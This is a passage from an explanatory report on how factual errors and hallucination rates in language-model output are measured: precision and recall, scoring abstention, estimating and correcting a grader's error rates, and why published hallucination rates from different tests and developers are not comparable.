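Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are substantially better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact prompts, three of the six models they tested had higher recall than precision. Their precision figures also look implausibly low. GPT-4o-mini got 13.3% on biographies, while GPT-4o scored above 90% on the same names in another study. They checked claims only against the passages they had retrieved for each prompt, and the figures are most likely low because those passages didn't cover most of what the models wrote.

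*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that precision and recall both ignore how information is ordered and grouped. A biography could include every reference fact and still present a career in a confusing order.

### The effect of length

Longer texts tend to have lower precision. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 500 words instead of 100, precision fell four points from 94.5%. On 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, the drop was smaller, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

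The fall is only four points, but the longer biographies also contain far more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many unsupported ones.

The study's evidence favours the explanation that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. For example, dividing the words between early life and personal life gave higher precision (85.4%) than writing at length about each (82.5%). Earlier errors seem to have little effect on later ones. A claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was (a correlation of about 0.1), but Zhao and colleagues found no effect beyond that.

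One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his start as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly dates the promotion to 2009. The model had produced the right year in the shorter text, so the error wasn't simply due to a lack of knowledge.

### Errors that matter more than others

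If a reader asks how many planets orbit the sun and gets a paragraph that begins with "nine", the reply has misled them even if the rest is accurate. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) found in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that such errors have little effect on the usual scores. They collected replies to 6,733 queries and had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in each. For instance, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in a reply about Geronimo.

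When GPT-4o falsified the key information, precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6% for questions with a single answer, and from 83.6% to 78.8% for open-ended requests. Precision hardly changed when GPT-4o deleted that information instead.

Wanner and colleagues then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and calculated precision for the vital claims alone. Falsifying the key information lowered this score from 72.8% to 48.7% on single-answer questions. The drop was much smaller on open-ended requests, from 82.7% to 75.4%. They also tried flagging any reply with at least one unsupported vital claim. This caught 74% of the falsified open-ended replies but also flagged 53% of the unaltered ones.

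The method has difficulty with open-ended text because so many of the claims seem vital. The unaltered open-ended replies averaged 11 vital claims, compared with four for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace.

An evaluator can also keep all the claims and give the important ones more weight:

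weighted precision = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Suppose two editors each choose four claims in Brandvik's biography to count three times. The first cares about Brandvik's career and picks her profession, her first major design, her reason for leaving the firm and her medal, which gives a weighted precision of 11 / 20, or 55%. The second wants the basic facts and picks her profession, her birth, the opening of the bridge and her death, which gives 13 / 20, or 65%. Both choices are reasonable, so an evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the verdicts. Wanner and colleagues don't specify where the weights should come from, but suggest the weights would have to reflect what users care about.

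A claim's importance is also different from the size of its error. Brandvik's birth year is wrong by two years, whereas the medal is invented. Labelling both claims vital would still treat the two errors as equally serious.

### Scoring abstention

Min and colleagues left refusals out of their scores, which helped ChatGPT because it declined far more often than InstructGPT. If each refusal had counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead would have shrunk from about 16 points to about eight (50.0% against 42.3%). Leaving refusals out can inflate the score of a model that avoids difficult subjects, but counting them as zero gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a biography in which everything is wrong. Min and colleagues report the response rate next to the score so that readers can take refusals into account.

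Many tests with short answers report only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this encourages guessing. A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a mark, and one that abstains has none. Two of the company's models got very different results on SimpleQA:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
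|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than uncertainty. Deducting just a twentieth of a mark for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, giving gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7 points out of 100 and o4-mini 20.3. If the deduction is a full mark, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

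In a long text, a model can abstain by leaving out a detail. Factual precision rewards leaving out uncertain details. Adding a claim to Brandvik's biography raises its expected precision only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the biography's current precision of 58.3%. F1@K has a much lower threshold. Until a text has K supported claims, adding another raises its expected score if the chance of support is more than S / (C + K), which is half the current F1@K. For Brandvik's biography with K = 10, that is 32%. A model that was only 40% sure of a date would therefore raise its expected F1@K by including it, so F1@K can reward guessing much as accuracy does on a quiz.

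An evaluator could extend OpenAI's proposal to long text by giving one point for each supported claim and deducting a penalty for each contradicted one. An omitted detail would score zero, like an abstention on a quiz. With a penalty of one point, Brandvik's biography gets 5 and the cautious text of four claims gets 4. With a penalty of two points, the biography gets 3, so the cautious text scores higher. The evaluator still has to decide how many supported claims offset one contradicted claim, but the penalty makes that choice explicit. This score also needs a check for padding, since trivial claims would earn points too.

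### Choosing a score

Factual precision is a sensible default for comparing models on the same prompts if the texts are of similar length and the evaluator also reports the number of supported claims. F1@K is useful for ranking models by a single number. The evaluator should choose K to suit the purpose of the text, not the models under test, and should publish precision separately.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's biographies needs separate rates for contradicted and inconclusive claims, because the two call for different responses. An encyclopedia editor also needs to know what is missing, which requires measuring recall against a list of facts, preferably compiled by people who know the subject. When the one crucial answer to a question is inside a long reply, a flag for errors in vital claims is more informative than an average. The all-or-nothing rule suits short texts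 in which any error is unacceptable, such as instructions for taking a medicine.

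## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

Any score for factual error depends on the grader's verdicts, and the grader can miss false claims or flag true ones. To estimate how often the grader is wrong, an evaluator can have people judge the same claims, or plant known errors in a text and count how many the grader catches.

A grader's recall is the share of false claims that it flags (a text's recall, by contrast, measures coverage). Its false-positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a grader flags 8 of the false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. The grader's recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

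### Comparing the grader with people

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI used a model with web access to look for errors in replies to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims this grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader had correctly spotted an error more often than the people had.

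That is encouraging, but an agreement figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. If 5% of claims are false, a grader that approves everything will still agree with a perfect human checker 95% of the time. Inspecting only the disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the people and the grader missed. OpenAI doesn't say how many claims people judged, and it gives no agreement figure for the separate o3 grader it used on biographies and LongFact replies.

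Obeso and colleagues ran a similar check on the model that labelled entities for their probes. A person searched the web for 50 of those entities without seeing the labels and reached the same verdict on 84%. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 71% to 92%.

### Planting errors

Planting errors in a text lets an evaluator measure how often a grader misses errors and how often it flags correct content, because the evaluator knows what is false. Obeso and colleagues had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation so that the grader couldn't rely on recognising the wording. A model then inserted subtle mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation, and the team recorded their locations. The grader caught 729 of 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked.

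The annotator never picked out the other 175 errors for checking, but it flagged every planted error it did check. Better extraction could therefore have raised its recall a lot, while better searching would have done little. A test like OpenAI's, in which people judge only the claims that the grader extracted, would have put the annotator's recall at 100%.

The false-positive rate depends partly on policy, because the team told the annotator not to guess about obscure details it couldn't confirm, and those details counted as errors.

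### Correcting a reported error rate

If an evaluator knows both rates, simple algebra can correct the grader's total. Flags come from false claims that the grader catches and from true claims that it wrongly rejects:

flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

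Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose the entity annotator flags 25% of the entities in a set of biographies. The estimated true rate is (0.25 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or about 14%. This assumes the 25% is a share of all the entities in the text. If it is a share of only the entities the annotator extracted, the correct recall to use is 100%, and the true rate among those entities is about 11%.

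The same formula can run the other way, from a true rate to the rate that this annotator would report.

| True error rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 23% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% |
| 10% | 22% | 64% |
| 5% | 19% | 79% |
| 2% | 17% | 91% |

A fixed false-positive rate matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their claims are true and can be flagged by mistake. If a model cut its true error rate from 10% to 2%, its reported rate would fall only from 22% to 17%.

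Lage and Ostermann compared automatic graders with the human verdicts on the 2023 biographies. Qwen, an open model, marked 57.2% of InstructGPT's claims as unsupported, almost exactly the human figure of 57.5%. But it marked 50.3% of ChatGPT's claims as unsupported, compared with 41.7% for the human graders, and 47.4% of the claims from PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three, compared with 28.5%. Testing the grader only on InstructGPT would have missed these larger errors.

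### How many human labels a correction needs

The two rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the corrected figure. Suppose the 25% comes from 1,000 entities, and the evaluator measured recall on 100 errors and the false-positive rate on 100 correct entities. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, without its small-sample adjustments, then gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 25% around the estimate of 14%. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so most of the labels should go to correct entities. With 170 correct entities and 30 errors, the interval narrows slightly, to about 5% to 23%.

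But if people checked 200 randomly chosen entities and ignored the annotator, the interval would be about 9% to 19%. The annotator makes so many mistakes that correcting for them reduces precision more than its extra verdicts increase it.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats human labels alone. If half of all claims are false, the grader has to judge at least 85% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones correctly. By the same formula, if only 5% are false, it has to get about 96% of each right. None of the seven graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was good enough, although one passed on an easier set. The thresholds are more useful here than the results, because the tests measured preference rather than factual accuracy.

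### Planted errors and natural ones

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that researchers plant errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, and vary from model to model. For their own test, they altered names, numbers and details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, making changes that ranged from obvious to subtle. Without web search, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 84% and 85% at telling altered text from unaltered text. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%.

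A planted error usually contradicts something a source states. If an evaluator changes the opening of Ottilie Brandvik's Skarn Bridge from 1958 to 1968, the newspaper report is enough to refute the new date. The medal the model invented for her is a more natural mistake, and refuting it took a complete list of winners. Unchanged Wikipedia text is also unusually easy to confirm, so a grader may wrongly flag more true claims about obscure people than a test with planted errors suggests. Obeso and colleagues accept that their test may overestimate how well the annotator does on real text.

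Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that results on synthetic errors may reflect how researchers made the errors. Qiu and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs of original and altered examples, and both improved on the test with planted errors. On outside test sets, the trained models got better at Chinese text but worse at English.

Qiu and colleagues report that, across the 14 models, scores on planted errors correlate strongly with success at detecting natural ones. This is a good reason to use planted errors when choosing between graders. It doesn't justify putting the rates from a planted test into the correction formula, because a grader could rank first on both kinds of error and still catch 90% of one kind and 60% of the other.

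*Mycelium* describes a compromise in which researchers make natural errors more likely instead of writing errors themselves. For example, they can withhold the document a model needs to answer a question. The model then makes its own mistakes, though probably not in the same proportions as in ordinary use.

### Graders that treat models differently

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on every model's text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When a newer Gemma model graded the answers, its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened this false gap to 21.8 points, with an interval of 12 to 34.

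The cause was the formula's denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate. It was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

The Gemma grader wrongly marked down a model from its own family rather than favouring it. Mistral Large, an unrelated grader, made much the same mistake. In OpenAI's tests, o3 did not obviously favour itself either, as it found far more errors in its own biographies than in those by gpt-5-thinking.

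The more serious worry is that a grader may have learned the same false facts as a related model, such as a wrong date, and so mark them correct. Qiu and colleagues found that models that make fewer errors when writing are also better at locating planted errors, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same knowledge. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of true claims and catches 80% of an unrelated model's errors but only 60% of a related model's. If 20% of each model's claims are false, the grader will report an error rate of 20% for the unrelated model and 16% for the related one.

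Web search should reduce this problem, because the grader reads evidence instead of relying on memory. A second grader helps only if it is likely to make different mistakes. Obeso and colleagues checked their labels from Claude Sonnet 4 against labels from Claude Opus 4, and their probes scored almost the same on both. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the two models come from the same developer.

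### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons treat somebody's judgment as the truth. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how safe this assumption is for research reports written by AI agents, which are long, technical and full of citations. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field and let them choose the reports they felt most confident checking. As a test, they hid claims with known answers among the rest, and students had to pass it to receive full payment.

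Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of those claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts caught at most about 73% of the planted errors, and that many only if they misjudged every sound claim.

Huang and colleagues then showed the experts an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each claim, and asked them to revise their own label only if the agent had the better evidence. In the first of three rounds, the agent was right on 73% of the hidden claims and the experts ended up right on 80%, better than either had managed alone. The experts switched from a wrong label to the agent's correct one on 22% of the claims, and gave up a correct label on 3%. On the 11% where both had started out wrong, neither found the right answer.

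The experts reached 90.9% in the next two rounds, which used stronger agents. Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the same claims. Still, people seem to be much better at weighing a specific objection than at finding every mistake in a long report unaided.

The team's grader, DeepFact-Eval, agreed with the final labels 83.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the experts had settled those labels partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a test to the graders used to build it. On two older test sets, their grader scored 84.6% and 82.0%, rising to 94.7% and 93.0% after experts reviewed the disagreements. Such a review can hardly lower a score, because nobody rechecks the labels on which the grader and the test set agree.

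Human labels are best treated as the output of another grader, with its own recall and false-positive rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a perfect grader flags those 50, and a human checker finds only 30 of them. If the human's labels were taken as correct, 20 of the perfect grader's 50 flags (40%) would be counted as mistakes. The problem is probably much smaller for biographies checked against one Wikipedia page, where annotators agree on about nine labels in ten, than for research reports.

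### What a sound grader costs

Huang and colleagues also recorded what the slower graders cost to run. All the graders in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Grader | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| *VERISCORE* | 52.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

*VERISCORE*'s main fault was rejecting sound claims. It wrongly flagged 63% of the supported sentences, compared with 12% for DeepFact-Eval, while both caught a little over three-quarters of the unsupported ones, as implied by their published scores. *VERISCORE* uses only search snippets as evidence, and the scoring rule failed a whole sentence if even one detail was unconfirmed. It should do better on biographies, which it was designed to handle.

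At $1.16 a claim, checking 500 biographies of 25 claims each would cost $14,500, and comparing ten models would cost $145,000. It is more sensible to run the cheap grader on everything and spend the rest of the budget checking a sample, as long as the evaluator uses the sample to correct the grader's total.

### A routine for checking a grader

The following procedure would suit a team that has run a grader on 10,000 claims and can afford to have people check about 500.

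1. *Sample flagged and unflagged claims separately.* A purely random sample would contain few errors if the model is good. Suppose the grader flagged 1,000 claims. The team might check 200 of those and 300 of the other 9,000, chosen at random within each group.

2. *Have two people label every claim.* They should search for evidence independently and without seeing the grader's verdict. Then they should compare their labels, look at the grader's evidence and settle the differences, as the experts in *DeepFact* did. The team should keep the original labels, because the rate of disagreement indicates how hard the claims were.

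3. *Weight the results.* Suppose 120 of the 200 flagged claims (60%) turn out to be false, and 6 of the 300 unflagged ones (2%). The estimated true rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or 7.8%. The grader's recall is then about 77% and its false-positive rate about 4%. This method needs no rates from elsewhere, but the checked claims must come from the same set of texts as the total.

4. *Plant some errors as well.* Six missed errors are too few to show what the grader tends to miss. A hundred planted ones would measure a recall of 80% to within about eight points. They should include false reasons and dropped conditions as well as wrong dates, and the team should hide some among the claims that people check. Someone should also read a few whole texts to look for claims that the grader never extracted.

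5. *Report an interval.* In this example it runs from about 6% to 9%, compared with 5% to 10% if people had checked 500 claims at random. The calculation treats claims as independent, but errors often cluster in the same text. Repeatedly resampling whole texts and recalculating the rate gives a more honest interval, which will usually be wider.

6. *Repeat the check for each model in a comparison.* Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's rates for every model, with intervals. If the rates clearly differ, the team shouldn't apply one shared correction. If the corrected error rates are too close to separate, the team should say so instead of ranking the models.

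## What published hallucination rates measure

Developers and testing firms usually publish a model's "hallucination rate" as a single percentage, but they use the term for several different quantities. The table gives six rates for gpt-5-thinking, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. The first five come from OpenAI and the last from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test that requires models to cite their sources.

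| Prompts | What the rate counts | Web search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | Claims with any error, out of all claims | Yes | 4.5% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | Replies with a major error, out of all replies | Yes | 4.8% |
| Biographies | Claims with an error, out of all claims | Yes | 1.0% |
| Biographies | Claims with an error, out of all claims | No | 3.7% |
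| SimpleQA's short questions | Wrong answers, out of all questions | No | 40% |
| *HALLUHARD*'s specialist questions | Mostly claims that fail a citation check | No | 64.8% |

The highest rate is about 65 times the lowest, yet all six could be accurate.

### Errors in typical conversations

The first two rates are closest to what a ChatGPT user would have seen. OpenAI let the models browse the web and used a grader to look for major and minor errors. The grader agreed with people on three-quarters of claims. OpenAI charted results for four models, including gpt-5-main, the faster model that answered most questions in ChatGPT.

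| Model | Claims with any error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal, but only by coincidence. Its replies contained about 7.5 claims on average. If errors fell on claims at random, an error rate of 4.5% per claim would put at least one error in about 29% of replies. The reply rate is much lower than that because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same replies. The chart doesn't give the share of replies with any error, which is the relevant figure for someone who can't accept even a small mistake.

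For biographies and LongFact prompts, one instance of o3 listed the claims in each reply that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances checked these claims in batches of ten, together with the prompt and the whole reply, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The whole reply should help the grader understand pronouns and restore conditions lost in splitting. But the list may omit an error in an irrelevant aside. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account of the results whether "unsure" claims count as errors, a choice that can change a rate as much as it did for Ottilie Brandvik's biography.

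### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's more recent reports, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), instead test models on real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of new replies that contain any factual error and the share that repeat the specific error the user flagged. The reports don't specify whether the models could browse.

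OpenAI plots the rates in charts and describes the findings in relative terms. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, where models reason least. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, include the same test.

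OpenAI warns that these rates are much higher than the true rates in everyday use. In a made-up example, suppose 5% of all prompts are hard for a model, which makes an error on 60% of the hard prompts and 2% of the rest. Its everyday error rate is 4.9%. If users flag a random selection of its errors, 61% of the flagged prompts will be hard ones, because hard prompts cause most of the errors. If the same model answers the flagged prompts again, it will make an error on about 37% of them.

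This kind of selection can also favour new models. The flagged prompts over-represent the older models' weak spots, and include a new model's weak spots only if an older model shared them. In the extreme case, where a new model had trouble with a completely different 5% of prompts, it would make errors on only about 3% of the flagged prompts, compared with 37% for the old model, even though the two are equally reliable in everyday use. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true advantage is presumably smaller, but this effect may account for some of the improvement on flagged conversations.

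The second rate is useful because the grader only has to check whether a reply repeats a flagged error. For the first rate, the grader has to extract and check every claim, and a longer reply has more chances to fail. Suppose a user had flagged the Aasgard Medal in Brandvik's biography. A new version that drops the medal but still gives the wrong birth year would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. A version that just said less about her could also pass the second. If the user flagged a true statement by mistake, a model that repeats it may lose credit.

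The GPT-5.6 card also includes forecasts based on ordinary conversations. OpenAI sampled past GPT-5.5 conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used a model to label the results for various kinds of bad behaviour. The forecast appears to show an increase in fabricated facts from GPT-5.5, whereas errors on flagged conversations fell slightly. OpenAI says the overall rate was very low and its judge for fabricated facts is imprecise. Both findings can be right, since the prompts differ and the forecast probably covers fabrications but not other factual errors.

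### Claims that must have a citation

For *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues wrote questions they expected to be hard instead of collecting prompts on which models had failed. They note that the GPT-5 family's error rate on LongFact can already be as low as about 1% without browsing, which leaves little room to measure progress. *HALLUHARD* has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

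Outside coding, the grader randomly selects up to five claims from each reply. It first checks whether the cited source exists and the citation details are right. Then it checks whether the source supports the claim, reading the full text if necessary, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The claim failed the second check because the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

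For these three subjects, the rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For coding, it is the share of replies that try to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The headline rate is the average of all four subjects:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | Not tested |

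These were leading models in early 2026, and their developers have since released better ones. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links it returned.

The average combines shares of claims with shares of replies and hides differences between subjects. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding. Search also helped models find real sources more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. For GPT-5.2-thinking on research questions, the share of claims with a bad citation fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think part of the reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found.

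A model can have a high rate on this test even if most of its statements are true. For example, a model might correctly write that the Skarn Bridge opened in 1958 but cite an article that doesn't mention the date. That claim fails even though it is true. A false claim with no citation may not be counted, because the grader extracts only claims that have citations. The rate therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 4.5%, though it is more useful to a lawyer who plans to rely on the citations.

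The grader is also less reliable when checking content than when checking sources. On about 120 claims from research replies, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about sources and 87.9% of the time about content. The annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time about sources and 92.5% of the time about content.

### Guesses when a model doesn't know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of short factual questions called AA-Omniscience. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain, an AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. The subjects include business, health, law and software engineering. The test measures what a model can recall, and it has an answer key, so it avoids most of the difficulties of open-ended text. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread, though. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience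 v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. If GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 70% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 18% of all questions wrong.

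A model can be more accurate than another, give fewer wrong answers and still have a higher rate. Suppose two models each face 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Not attempted | 30 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Hallucination rate | 20 / 50 = 40% | 12 / 20 = 60% |

Most users would prefer Model B, which gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But it guesses more often on the few questions it can't answer, and the rate measures only that. The two models' rates also come from different sets of questions, since the ones B can't answer are presumably harder than many of the ones A can't answer.

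The real leader looks much like Model B. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The models with the lowest rates included two versions of Google's Gemini 4, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only about 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably got a low rate by declining most questions rather than by knowing the answers.

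In its SimpleQA results, OpenAI uses the same label for a different fraction, the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. A third option is to divide the wrong answers by only the questions the model attempted. The next table shows all three rates, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
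|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The mini version of gpt-5-thinking hallucinates less than the full version by OpenAI's definition, and far less by Artificial Analysis's. Yet an answer from the mini version is more likely to be wrong, because that version attempts only about half of the questions and gets more than half of those wrong. Readers deciding whether to trust an answer need the middle column, while the last column is more useful for judging whether a model will decline to answer questions it would get wrong.

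Even rates with the same definition may come from different versions of a test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, with only a modest increase in accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%. Removing easy questions should affect the hallucination rate less than it affects accuracy, because the rate's denominator excludes questions a model gets right. But some of the increase may still come from the change in questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

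### Answers that change from day to day

Most published rates come from asking each question once or a few times, but for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It judges the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with answers they had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

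Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. With only 22 questions, mostly relevant to the UK, the study is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

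Asking the same questions repeatedly can also distinguish models with the same average error rate. Suppose one chatbot is always wrong about the same fifth of a set of questions, while another has a one-in-five chance of being wrong each time it answers any question. Both have an average error rate of 20%. But if each question is asked once a day and the answers are independent, the second chatbot will give at least one wrong answer to about 79% of the questions over a week. Users could catch many of the second chatbot's errors by asking again, but this wouldn't help with the first.

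A single day's score for the second chatbot would also be unreliable. On 22 questions, it would average 4.4 wrong answers, but anywhere from 1 to 8 would be unremarkable. Its measured error rate could therefore go from 5% to 36% from one day to the next without any change to the model.

### Percentages without a starting point

Companies often announce improvements as relative reductions, such as the "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" that OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.5 Instant. Readers can't tell how many errors remain unless they also know the starting rate. A 52.5% reduction could lower an error rate from 40% to 19%, removing 21 errors per 100 claims, or from 2% to 0.95%, removing about one.

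OpenAI says that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on LongFact prompts and biographies, with or without browsing. It also reports o3's error rates, so readers can see how much the starting rate matters. For biographies without browsing, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.7%, or by about 20 errors per 100 claims. With browsing, it fell from 5.7% to 1.0%, or by about five errors per 100 claims. The relative improvement was similar, but a reader would notice a much larger change in the biographies written without browsing.

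"Fewer claims" is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer false claims by writing less. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main's error rate on typical ChatGPT prompts was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per reply (5.9 against 6.8). These figures imply that GPT-4o made about one incorrect claim per reply and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a reduction of 38%. The share of replies with a major error fell by 44%. A company could truthfully advertise any of these three reductions, but only the 26% figure accounts for the shorter replies.

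### A checklist for reading a rate

Suppose a company advertises a hallucination rate of 2%. These questions would help a reader work out what that means.

- **Where did the prompts come from?** An error rate of 2% would be poor for questions about capital cities and remarkable for questions about obscure court cases. If the prompts came from earlier failures, the rate is useful for comparing models but not for predicting everyday errors.
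- **What is the unit?** If 2% of claims are wrong and a reply contains 25 claims, as many as 40% of replies could contain an error even if errors are scattered at random.
- **What counts as an error?** The 2% might include only claims that evidence contradicts, while another 30% have no evidence either way. It might also include only major errors, or include true claims with bad citations.
- **What is the denominator?** If a model declined half the questions and got 2% of all questions wrong, 4% of its actual answers were wrong.
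- **Which tools and settings did the model use?** A rate measured with web search doesn't apply to an app that uses the same model without it. OpenAI notes that many requests from developers' software don't use browsing.
- **How accurate was the grader?** If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, about half of the reported errors could be false alarms. It may also have missed many real errors.
- **How large was the sample?** Two errors in 100 claims are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The evaluator should also have asked the same questions more than once.
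- **Does the comparison use the same test?** The prompts, grader and version of the test should all match. If the company says that 2% is a 60% reduction, the earlier rate should be 5%, and the replies should be about as long as before.
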